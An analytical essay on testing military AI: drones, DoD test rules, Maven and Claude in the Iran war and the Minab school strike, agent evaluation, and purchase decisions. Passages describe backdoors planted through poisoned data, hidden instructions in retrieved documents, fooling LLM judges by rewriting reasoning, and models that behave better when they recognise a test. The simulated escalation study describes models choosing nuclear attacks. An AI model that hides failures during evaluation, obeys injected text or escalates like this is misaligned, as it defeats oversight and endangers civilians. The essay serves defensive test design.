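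DOT&E holds that digital models must be coupled with live data to validate them and keep them up to date. This is hardest for the events where simulation is most attractive, such as collisions. Testers cannot crash hundreds of drones into helicopters to validate a simulation, but they can check its parts, such as how far away the drone detects a helicopter and how sharply it turns. They can then compare real and simulated passes at 500, 200 and 100 metres. If the simulator becomes less accurate as the distance shrinks, its prediction for 20 metres deserves little trust.

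Mixing real and simulated elements also helps. A real drone can fly in empty airspace while its software receives data about a simulated helicopter on a collision course. The drone's reaction is real, and nobody is in danger. The military calls such mixtures "live, virtual, constructive" (LVC), where "live" means real people with real equipment, "virtual" means real people in simulators, and "constructive" means simulated forces.

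Simulations are most useful for finding dangerous conditions and comparing how designs perform in them. When a simulation produces a collision, engineers can look for the cause and try to reproduce it safely. They learn much less from a simulation without collisions, because the simulator may leave out something that would cause one in the field. They also need other evidence of how often the dangerous conditions occur.

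### A passive enemy

The assurance case also assumes that the enemy will not adapt. Suppose 5% of the vehicles in a test are under a certain kind of netting, and the model finds 90% of all the vehicles but only 40% of the netted ones. If the enemy discovers this and puts the same netting over 80% of its vehicles, recall falls to about 51%, even though the model's detection rates for vehicles with and without netting have not changed.

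Kwik adds that the attacker has an easier job than the defender, because the attacker needs only one weakness to exploit, while the defender has to find and fix weaknesses without knowing which one the attacker will use.

An enemy who can alter a model's training data may plant a backdoor long before the battle. The model then behaves normally until a chosen trigger, such as a painted symbol, appears in its input. Testers cannot try every possible trigger, so they also need other defenses. The National Academies recommend restricting access to the data and adding a monitor to detect poor performance in use. Testers can then imitate a backdoor attack that makes the model fail and check whether the monitor detects the failure. They should also consider ordinary hacking, which the National Academies say may be an even larger risk.

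### The Pentagon's manual for operational testers

The Department of Defense addresses many of these problems in DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024. The manual covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and distinguishes four datasets:

| Dataset | Use | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers teach the model with it | Nobody may use it to evaluate operational performance |
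| Validation | Developers check learning and adjust settings | It comes from the same population as the training data |
| Test | Developers and testers measure what the finished model can do | Both have access to it |
| Independent test | Testers estimate performance in operations | Developers never see it, and it shares no item with the other sets |

"Validation" here is machine-learning jargon and has nothing to do with validating a simulation.

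The independent test set must represent real operations and draw on existing scenarios, such as those in defence plans. It should include familiar and new kinds of example, as well as faulty inputs, and testers should enlarge it over time. A "trusted agent" helps maintain the set, and the testing organisations must withhold it from the developers. Contracts must give testers access to the developer's own data and models.

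Secrecy matters because developers can fit a model to a test without meaning to. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions, each truly right 90% of the time, and testers score them all on the same 500 pictures. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best will score about 92.5% by luck. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows with every round of feedback. Testers should limit how often they report scores and add new pictures.

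The rule that the sets share no item still allows them to contain nearly identical items. A developer could train on one frame of a tank, and the test could include another frame filmed a second later. Testers can prevent this by reserving whole flights, places and individual vehicles for the independent set. The manual also allows synthetic data in that set, in which case the result again depends on how faithful the simulation is.

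The manual requires tests of the model within the whole system, covering the other components, the users, the consequences of errors, and any compression or conversion of the model for different hardware. Tests of the model by itself are optional and may cover areas such as security, bias and resistance to attack. Testers also examine whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its operating envelope. Live-fire tests must include attacks on the AI, such as poisoned data and inputs designed to deceive it.

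Testing continues after delivery. The programme manager has to set out in advance what will trigger new tests, such as new sensors or a changed threat. Testers must help detect data drift in good time and support safeguards such as automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version. The manual doesn't specify how quickly drift must be detected, how large the independent set should be or what score is good enough. This lets programmes adapt their standards to different missions, but it also lets them choose standards they can easily meet.

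The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI "and other advanced types of AI". The department intends to update it when test procedures for these types mature. Until then, the manual covers an image classifier but not the language model in Maven.

The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the department's new name, showed no amendment to the manual as of July 2026. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the university that trains Pentagon buyers, also listed no change to the parent instruction up to its latest entry, in April 2026. The rules may be weaker in practice than the text suggests. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that, under a January 2026 strategy, a Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements that are not in statute, which presumably include much of the manual.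 The strategy also requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. Many of these are generative models, for which the manual has no testing procedure.

### Iterative assessment throughout deployment

Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute, an international law centre in The Hague, argues that armies should keep reassessing an AI system for as long as they use it. His main concern is harm to civilians. States party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must check that a new weapon is lawful, and many do so once, before adopting it. Some repeat the review if the weapon changes.

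Kwik describes a hypothetical case in which autonomous drones pass extensive tests but mistake civilians for targets when they see a local clothing pattern from a particular angle. Rules that require a new review only after a modification would miss this problem, because the army's knowledge has changed but the software and the clothing have not. Kwik would make every approval provisional and revise it as evidence arrives from the field.

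In his example, the drones fly for a month because each platoon treats its own incident as a freak accident. Pooling the reports would help. Suppose tests led the army to expect one misidentification in 200 flights, and each of ten platoons flies 40 times in the month. A platoon that records one misidentification has little reason for alarm, since it had an 18% chance of at least one even if the test rate holds in the field. Eight across all ten platoons would be good reason for alarm, because the army should expect about two in 400 flights and would see eight or more by chance only about once in 900 such months.

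Commanders would not need to know the cause before acting. They might ground the drones, or fly them only after checking that no local civilians are nearby. Kwik rejects a third response, looking only for people in distinctive clothes, because at that stage the link with clothing is only a guess.

The most serious objection is that the method depends on learning from failures, which in this case are civilian deaths. Kwik accepts that the method cannot prevent the first accident and presents it as an addition to testing. A supplier or an impatient ministry might still use "provisional" approval to justify deploying a system that is not ready.

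The method also needs information that armies often don't collect. Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan finding that US assessments after attacks were slow and often incomplete, and that they rarely covered harm to civilians. Most focused on whether the attack had achieved its military aim. Tracking civilian harm after every strike diverts drones and analysts from other work, and Kwik concedes that the full scheme takes a great deal of time and labour. Automatic logging would reduce the burden, but a log of the software's inputs and outputs can't show who was killed.

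### Readiness measures designed for AI

Browne, a US Air Force test pilot, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, focus on the decision to deploy. Armed forces often rate a technology's maturity on a nine-point scale of technology readiness levels. Level 1 means that researchers have observed the basic principles, level 7 that a prototype has worked in an operational environment, and level 9 that the finished system has operated successfully there. An AI system that reaches level 7 in the desert could still fail in a forest.

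Browne and Bailey would add five criteria, each with a minimum standard:

- Alignment: the system's behaviour fits the commander's intentions, the law and the rules of engagement.
- Justified confidence: tests in varied conditions, including difficult ones, support the claimed performance.
- Governance: somebody is responsible for versions, monitoring and a way to shut the system down.
- Data readiness: the data cover the intended missions, and new data will arrive as conditions change.
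- Human readiness: users have the training and procedures to work with the system and know its limits.

Under this scheme, a drone trained only on summer pictures would score low on data readiness for winter, even if it had flown well in July. Reviewers might also have caught the Air Force program's problem before anyone connected the second sensor, by asking which viewing angles the data covered. They probably would not have found Kwik's clothing pattern, because nobody knew to look for it.

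The scheme is less exact than a numbered scale suggests. Browne and Bailey offer examples but no fixed pass marks, so two assessors could disagree about whether a system is aligned or its users are ready. They report no trial on a real programme. They acknowledge that some judgments would be subjective and that governance could become a formality. They also expect higher costs and delays, since an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties and its users can't finish training until it is nearly complete.

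A single level would also leave out the conditions that matter. Any statement that a system is "ready" should specify the place, season, version and task, much like the claim in an assurance case. Browne and Bailey would allow a system with a known weakness into service in an emergency if leaders record the risk and take precautions. This is realistic, but nearly every purchase can look like an emergency in wartime.

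A buyer who can't afford both proposals in full should fund the checks before deployment first, because they can reveal some faults before anyone is hurt. Even a simple system for pooling incident reports would then reveal some of the remaining faults.

### Re-testing during a war

Either proposal needs staff, and the Pentagon has few people for the related job of overseeing responsible AI. It reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The division that guides their responsible use had filled three of its ten posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council where parts of the department could share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told GAO they had difficulties during that time that more collaboration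 could have eased.

War makes re-testing even harder, because ranges, drones and experienced crews are needed for the fighting and both sides keep changing their methods. If a full series of test flights takes 12 days and the developer sends an update every week, each version will be replaced before its tests are finished.

Testers can shorten the retesting of updated software by doing it in stages. On the first day, they run regression tests on preserved recordings. Over the next few days, they fly the update in the conditions that caused the original fault and in a few that did not. Units can then use it with extra checks while the longer trials continue. The previous version should stay available on every drone so that crews can return to it.

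The acceptable risk at each stage depends on what the system does. Suppose recall in snow has fallen to 50%, and an update finds 85% of the same recorded vehicles. If an analyst checks every alarm from a reconnaissance drone, the army would probably be right to install the update at once. If an attack drone strikes without human approval, the update could introduce a new kind of false alarm that kills people before anyone discovers it. The army should then require a person to approve each attack until the flights are complete, or stop using the drone in snow.

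## Testing language models and agents used in command

Software that summarises the intelligence on a building or suggests which target to strike first is harder to score than a drone's recognition model, because experts may disagree about the right answer. When a recognition model changes, testers can replay old footage and count how many vehicles the new version labels correctly. The Pentagon's manual for operational testers does not cover generative AI, but US forces' main targeting system included a language model when they went to war with Iran in February 2026.

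### Claude's role in the Iran campaign

The US military has publicly confirmed that it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through large amounts of data in seconds, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said at a Palantir conference on 12 March that Maven had identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action for US units to follow, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. These statements are about AI tools in general and Maven as a whole, so they don't establish which tasks Claude performed.

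Press accounts of Claude's role disagree. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) says that it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But a New York Times report carried in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* says that Claude does not directly create targets, and instead helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Some of the disagreement may be about wording, since reporters could be using "point of interest" and "suggested target" for the same thing.

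A tester would need to know which account is right. If Claude proposes targets, the test has to measure how many civilian sites it includes. If it only ranks targets that people have already approved, the test mainly has to check whether the order is sensible. Military Times also cites Defense Department data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure the quality of Claude's rankings or summaries.

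### The inquiry into the Minab school strike

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, the wall separating them was built between 2013 and 2016.

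The United States opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found that its own forces were at fault. Investigators planned to interview everyone involved, from those who planned the strike to those who carried it out, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Pentagon also delayed a related intelligence review, according to CNN reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By mid-October the Pentagon had still not released the investigators' report, though officials said the work had been nearly complete for months. The public knows of the findings only through unnamed officials, most of whom spoke to Bloomberg.

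Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that in 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The warning never reached the people who prepared the strike. Before the war, staff used Maven to do much of the work on target lists in minutes instead of hours, and no Pentagon specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

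Earlier accounts gave AI a smaller role. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials blamed the people who compile target lists from intelligence and satellite photographs. The compound had probably been on such a list for years. These accounts are compatible with the later findings, because AI could have contributed to the strike without choosing the school if people skipped a check they thought the software was doing.

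| Question | Reported evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Whose missile was it? | Fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have | Very little |
| Did anyone know the site had changed? | The analyst's note from 2019 | Whether staff with more time would have found it |
| Did staff rely on Maven to catch old data? | Officials' accounts of the inquiry | How many did, and whether it changed the decision |
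| Did Claude handle this target? | Accounts of Maven as a whole | What Claude received and what it produced |

To answer the last question, investigators would need a log that includes Claude's instructions, source documents and replies. Even a complete log can't show what would have happened without Maven. To estimate that, four groups of staff could check the same reconstructed target files, with or without Maven and with either minutes or hours to finish. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the software from the effect of time pressure.

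A much simpler test before the war might have exposed the misunderstanding. Testers could have asked operators which checks Maven performs, then given them a file with an old photograph and seen whether anyone looked for a newer one. Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that the tools have found some anomalies. A buyer would also need to know their recall and false-alarm rate to judge them.

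In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that, according to former officials, the AI systems largely worked as programmed but people may have been unable to keep up. Keeping up depends partly on staffing. If properly checking a target takes half an hour, checking 1,000 takes 500 hours, which 63 people could do in an eight-hour shift. A military with thousands of intelligence staff could assign that many, provided commanders were willing to wait.

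### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

Agents are harder to test than a model that answers one question at a time, because they choose which sources to consult and what to do next. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing methods can support that promise.

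One study collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and included interviews with about a dozen experts. It identified what each method assumes about the system under test and grouped the resulting eight assumptions into four clusters. For each assumption, it gave an invented example of an agent that violates it.

Specifiability means that testers can describe the system well enough in advance to choose representative tests. It covers three assumptions:

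- Testers can sort behaviour into groups and try an example from each. An agent that allocates forces might move a maintenance unit between support areas, or move the unit that protects the main attack an hour before it starts. Both are reassignments, so a successful test of the harmless one would seem to cover the disastrous one.
- Testers know what inputs the system will receive. An agent that maintains a map of ships chooses which sensors to query. If testers jam a radar, it may turn to different sources, and they can't easily tell whether the jamming or the new sources made the map worse. A document it retrieves may even contain hidden instructions that the model follows.
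- The system's connections to other systems stay the same. When another country joins a coalition, its software brings new data, rules of engagement and chains of authority that nobody included in the original test.

Stability means that a result remains true when testers repeat the trial or when the system has been in service for a while:

- Repeated trials are independent samples of the same behaviour. Two staffs may give a planning agent the same problem and get different plans, because each step starts from the result of the one before. If each step has a 98% chance of being sound and one bad step spoils the plan, a 20-step plan will be sound only 67% of the time.
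- Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change. An agent that keeps a map through a change of watch may pass on its own guesses along with what the sensors detected. Those guesses affect its later answers, but the model file still has the same hash, so nobody orders a new test.
- The system's objective stays fixed. An agent that changes the army's priorities may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent. The resulting order looks the same.

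Composability means that tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole. Suppose one agent plans supplies, another strikes and a third reconnaissance. Each plan may be sound on its own, but the plans can't work together if each assumes that the army is in a different place. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment outside the military in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, compared with less than 3% when attacking either model alone.

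A system is supervisable if its operator understands it and has the authority and time to stop it. An agent that reassigns units whenever their status changes will create the most work for the supervising officer when the battle is moving fastest. If the officer approves almost everything, the agent is in effect making the decisions. The review identifies this problem but leaves most of the remedies to human factors specialists.

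### Damage to the argument and to the evidence

Richard and colleagues claim that agents leave the evidence intact but weaken the argument connecting it to a conclusion. Suppose a planning agent passed 190 of 200 trials in March and has since acquired new tools and three months of memories. The March record is still accurate, but it no longer supports the conclusion that the agent will do equally well in June. Similarly, results from parts tested separately can be accurate without supporting a conclusion about the whole system. The distinction is useful because a buyer might otherwise accept many genuine results as proof of how a changed system will perform.

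A reliability figure can be wrong even for the test conditions if the agent carries memory from one trial to the next. Suppose testers run 100 trials and wipe the agent's memory after every 20. Trials within each group of 20 are not independent, because earlier ones can affect later ones, so a figure that treats all 100 as independent is wrong. Wiping the memory before every trial would solve this, but the testers would then be studying an agent without the memory it will have in service.

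Scores are also poor evidence if testers can't reliably tell a good plan from a bad one. Some researchers have a second language model grade the agent's steps. The review reports that rewording the grading instructions without changing their meaning can change the verdict. Changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, can raise these judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

The paper's conclusion therefore holds for raw records, which remain true whatever happens later, but not always for the error rates that testers calculate from them. A buyer can deal with a weak argument by making a narrower claim or checking the agent in service, but if the measurement itself is faulty, testers have to repeat the test with a better design.

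The review does not show how large these effects are. The effects are inferred from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods, not from running an agent. The review also relies on public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems.

### Narrower claims, expiry conditions and owners

Richard and colleagues would ask testers to support ten kinds of claim, each narrower than whether an agent is good at planning. One is that the agent is fit for a particular role in stated conditions, such as drafting supply plans for one brigade. Another is that a separate monitor, like the one on the X-62A, can block the agent's most dangerous actions, such as sending an order that lacks approval.

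Testers need to know how much an agent's behaviour normally varies before they can detect a change in it. They run the same task many times with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory, and record every step. If the agent's behaviour later falls outside that range, they can replay a recorded run and change one item in its memory at a time to find the cause. They can also keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, give it a sample of the live inputs and compare its answers with those of the agent in service. A difference may be a fault, or the agent in service may have learned something useful. Researchers have yet to validate many of these methods in military command.

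Some uncertainty will remain, and the review proposes to manage it with expiry conditions and assigned ownership. An expiry condition states when a piece of evidence stops counting. Ownership means that a named person or office is responsible for what the tests couldn't establish. For the supply-planning agent, an approval might include these terms, all of them invented:

| Event | What expires | Who must act |
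|---|---|---|
| 90 days pass | The whole approval | The official who granted it |
| The agent gains a new database or subagent | Test results for the combined system | The programme manager |
| It disagrees with its frozen copy on more than 10% of plans | The claim that its behaviour is stable | The test organisation |
| Officers miss more than one in ten planted errors | The claim that people check its plans | The unit's commander |

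If the reported findings on the Minab strike are correct, Palantir did not consider itself responsible for detecting outdated intelligence, while some staff expected its software to detect it. An approval that named the person responsible for detecting it would have forced someone to settle the question before the war.

The hardest part is choosing the limits. Nobody knows whether 10% disagreement is dangerous or harmless, and Richard and colleagues list this kind of calibration as a main unsolved problem. Commanders will also be tempted to renew an expired approval without new tests, especially if they would otherwise have to switch off an agent during a battle. They might be more likely to respect an expiry condition that only reduced what the agent could do, for example by stopping it from sending requests to other systems.

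### The Defense Innovation Unit's test harness

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a "harness" that could test AI models from any supplier. Peck reports that the government wanted to assess new models against its own missions as soon as developers released them. The harness would break complex abilities into smaller, measurable tasks, define a good score for each and present the results in a form decision-makers can use.

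The test would compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, while experts assessed the users' workload. All three results are necessary. Suppose people find 80% of the outdated files, the AI finds 90% and the team finds 85%. The team would look like a success if compared only with people alone, but it did worse than the AI alone, probably because people rejected some of the AI's correct warnings.

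Testers could reproduce the simulated stress and network failures exactly, so two models could face the same lost messages in the same order, which no field exercise can guarantee. For adversarial testing, a program would send the models hostile prompts and other known attacks. Like any deliberate search for failures, this would find weaknesses but not measure how often they matter.

Several of the eight assumptions would still cause problems. Starting every agent with an empty memory would reveal little about an agent that has been working for months, so the harness would also have to load saved memories. The Defense Innovation Unit also wanted a test that gives no supplier or design a systematic advantage, so the tasks would have to change often enough to prevent anyone from tuning a model to them.

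### Two ways of studying model outputs

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, tested language models in a simulated international crisis. In each run, one model controlled eight fictional countries that interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three situations (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyber-attack) and ran each combination ten times.

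All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a simulated country used nuclear weapons. The researchers scored each action, giving higher scores to more serious escalation. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 even though nobody had started a war.

The study used models from 2023 and had no human players for comparison, so it can't show that current models behave the same way or that people would have been more restrained. Its most useful lesson for testers is to repeat runs, because a single run could easily have missed the nuclear attacks, which are the outcomes a buyer would most want to know about.

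Nias, Aryal and colleagues (2026) present a framework called Project Comprehension in *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, a paper for a symposium of the AI research association AAAI. They put models through realistic operational scenarios and examine the outputs afterwards, rather than marking each one as a success or failure. People label the outputs for how easy they are to interpret and how uncertain they seem. The paper also classifies the ways a model's reasoning or communication can break down.

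Suppose a model writes, "The site is a naval facility," and its source is ten years old. An ordinary accuracy test would mark the sentence wrong. A forensic review could add that the model gave no date, expressed no doubt and made the claim sound ready to act on. This would help a developer fix the problem and an investigator understand why an officer believed the sentence. But "forensic" here mainly means examination after the event. Nias and colleagues also describe their results as early. People's impressions of an output can't replace a measured error rate, because a clear and suitably cautious sentence may still be false.

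### When a model recognises a test

Even a well-measured error rate can mislead if the model behaves differently in tests than in real work. A test may contain clues that it is a test, such as invented place names, unusually tidy documents or a database that always responds at once. The model may have learned from its training data that such exercises call for especially careful answers, so its behavior can change even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

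Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured failure rate will be:

(10% × 2%) + (90% × 0%) = 0.2%

In 1,000 trials, testers would expect about two failures instead of 20.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Models could often tell the difference when asked, but this alone doesn't show that they behave differently when tested.

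To check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, testers can give it two versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. They can also replay preserved messages from real operations, or insert test cases into a unit's ordinary work during an exercise. If the failure rate is higher in the more realistic version, they should trust that figure more. If there is no difference, the signs may not have affected the model, or it may have detected that both versions were tests.

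### Legal tests and the dispute over targeting

The law of armed conflict judges attacks and the people responsible for them. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, a conclusion the White House rejected. Software can't comply with the law on a commander's behalf, but testers can measure whether it helps or hinders the people who have to:

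| Legal rule | What it requires | What a trial could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only military targets | How many civilian sites the staff approve with and without the model |
| Precautions | Do everything feasible to verify the target and limit harm to civilians | How many outdated or contradictory files they catch in the time available |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage | How far estimates of the civilians present differ from the true number |

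None of these rules sets a maximum error rate, and the last one requires a judgment that no score can replace. Testers could still check the legal justifications that Claude reportedly drafts. They might give it files on 100 proposed strikes, half of which military lawyers have already rejected, and count how many of the rejected strikes it justifies. A model that justifies nearly every strike would be worse than having no model, because it would make bad decisions look legally reviewed.

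In *Testing the Limits*, Sarah Shoker and Jessica Dorsey argue that states should have to prove, before deployment, that language models and agents used in command can operate within the law. Shoker formerly led geopolitics work at OpenAI, and Dorsey is a professor of international law. They object that AI companies mostly test for other dangers and leave out decision support in war. Language models can give wrong answers in confident language, and training them to please users may encourage people to defer to them. In Gaza, some Israeli soldiers reportedly had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000.

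The critics also doubt that AI has made strikes safer for civilians. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, counted nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia. These findings are good reasons to distrust broad claims of precision, but we can't tell from them how many people would have died without AI. The Somalia findings also concern older systems, so they are weak evidence about language models.

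Supporters of controlled use reply that people working without AI also make terrible mistakes. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the error at Minab, since an internet search could have revealed the school, which also appeared in Iranian business listings. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, wants future training to find the right balance between people and machines. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians has developed a layer of civilian data for Maven and an AI assistant. The centre says these cut the time to validate such data by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified this and that faster checking isn't necessarily more accurate. The centre's staff fell from about 40 to nine during 2025.

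The critics have not shown that language models are unfit for every task in targeting, but they are right to put the burden of proof on the armed forces, because the people who would suffer from a mistake have no say in the purchase. Their opponents have yet to show that the models catch outdated intelligence reliably. At present the armed forces are far from meeting that burden for a model that proposes or ranks hundreds of targets a day, because staff can't check its work at that speed.

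Using a model to look for reasons not to strike is easier to defend than using one to find targets, because a false warning wastes some of an analyst's time, while a strike on a false target can kill a classroom of children. The danger is that analysts will stop looking for problems themselves, as some staff apparently did before the Minab strike. An army could reduce this risk by making analysts record their own judgment before they see the model's answer, and by planting outdated files to test whether analysts still catch them.

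## Turning test evidence into a purchase decision

An official deciding whether to buy a language model, a drone or a command system can buy it, buy it with restrictions, test it further or reject it. A restriction might limit the language model to looking for reasons not to strike, or the drone to reconnaissance. Further testing takes time and money, so it makes sense only if the result could change the decision.

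### What a test is worth

Suppose a buyer thinks a system has a 60% chance of being good. Buying it gains $200 million if it is good and loses $100 million if it is bad, counting military benefits and harm as well as money. The expected gain from buying it untested, in millions of dollars, is:

0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = 80

The buyer could first run a test that 90% of good systems pass, but so do 20% of bad ones. That gives four possible outcomes:

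| | Passes | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good system | 54% | 6% | 60% |
| Bad system | 8% | 32% | 40% |
| Total | 62% | 38% | 100% |

If the buyer buys only after a pass, the expected gain is:

0.54 × 200 − 0.08 × 100 = 100

The test saves $32 million on average by keeping out bad systems and loses $12 million by turning away good ones, so it is worth up to $20 million in cost and delay. If it costs $8 million to run and each month of waiting costs another $5 million, it stops being worthwhile after just over two months.

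The test's value depends heavily on the starting estimate of 60%. A supplier will suggest a higher number, but a buyer can look at how earlier systems did. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, found only about half of the systems it judged over nine years to be fully effective. Starting from 50%, the same test is worth $30 million. A buyer who is already 90% sure would still expect to gain by buying after a failed test, so the test is worth nothing to that buyer. Officials who would buy whatever the result should either skip the test and save the money or ask why they are so confident.

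A more dangerous system justifies a stricter test. Suppose a bad system would cost $1 billion instead of $100 million, because it might attack friendly troops or civilians. Buying it untested would then lose $280 million on average, while buying it only if it passes would gain $28 million. If the testers could reduce the share of bad systems that pass from 20% to 5%, the expected gain would rise by $60 million. With the original loss of $100 million, the same improvement would add $6 million.

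Restrictions are most useful when the evidence is mixed. Suppose that, in the original example, buying the system for reconnaissance only would gain $100 million if it is good and lose $25 million if it is bad. The best choice then depends on how likely the system is to be good once the results are in:

| Chance that the system is good | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | Reject |
| 20% to 43% | Buy with restrictions |
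| Above 43% | Buy without restrictions |

A pass raises the chance from 60% to 87%, and a failure lowers it to 16%, so this test leads to either a full purchase or a rejection. A less decisive trial could leave the chance too low for a full purchase but too high for a rejection.

Officials can only estimate these gains and losses, and the civilians who might die have no say in the estimates. The calculation is still useful because people who disagree must say whether they disagree about the system's quality, the harm it could do, or what would be lost by waiting.

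### Experiments and acceptance tests

The calculation counts failures against the system, but many military trials don't, because their purpose is to find faults while engineers can still fix them.

| | Experiment | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find faults and learn how to fix them | Decide whether to buy |
| Conditions | Often those most likely to break the system | Those of the missions it is meant for |
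| Changes during the trial | As many as the engineers need | None, or the count starts again |
| Pass mark | Unnecessary | Fixed in advance |
| A failure | Useful if someone finds the cause | Evidence against buying |

People often confuse the two, as they did when Reuters and the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 on failures of equipment from the arms company Anduril. That month a US military plane released one of its Altius drones over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to test whether it could take flight and conduct surveillance. The drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground, according to an Air Force test summary described in OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test.

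In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. Boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, and towing them to shore took until 9 a.m. the next day, according to a Journal excerpt in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that idled at more than a dozen. It also reports that a mechanical problem damaged the engine of Anduril's uncrewed fighter jet in August, before a planned flight. Keegan's *WSJ* adds that a crash during an interceptor test started a 22-acre fire.

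Anduril acknowledged its failures, telling the Journal, "We do fail… a lot". According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company runs thousands of tests a year with more than 200 engineers at six sites, and considers setbacks a normal part of development. In one Altius trial, it found a software fault that made the launch tube recoil dangerously, paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew successfully two days later. It also said it had fixed the boats' software before testing resumed. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that the bad press was what happens "when you disrupt an industry".

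The company is right that a crash in an experiment doesn't prove a product is bad. If engineers never saw a failure, they would probably be testing too gently. But an experiment has to be safe for the people around it, and the drifting boats became a hazard to other vessels. In a follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The sailors' accusation is more serious than the breakdown, because the military can't take sensible precautions if a supplier misleads it about the state of the software.

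Anduril's good results need as much scrutiny as its failures. A spokesperson called the incidents "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, according to a copy of the Reuters report on LexisNexis. Neither figure gives the number of releases, which a buyer would need to calculate how often the drone fails on release. The successful flight two days after the launch-tube fix is encouraging but weak evidence. If the fault still occurred in one launch in ten, the next launch would have had a 90% chance of avoiding it.

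Anduril also said that an Army brigade with its Ghost X drone performed "300 percent more effectively" against the opposing force than units without it, which literally means four times as effectively. The reply Chomsky describes doesn't define effectiveness or explain how the units compared in skill, equipment or mission. If Anduril treats failures in such events as part of learning, it can't reasonably treat successes in them as proof that the product works.

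DroneXL (2025) reports that the Pentagon announced a $50 million contract for Altius "testing, training and supportability" on the day of the crashes, and presents the contract as a decision to buy more despite the setbacks. More testing is a sensible response to a crash. The training and support are harder to judge without knowing whether the Air Force had already seen enough successful flights to justify keeping the drone.

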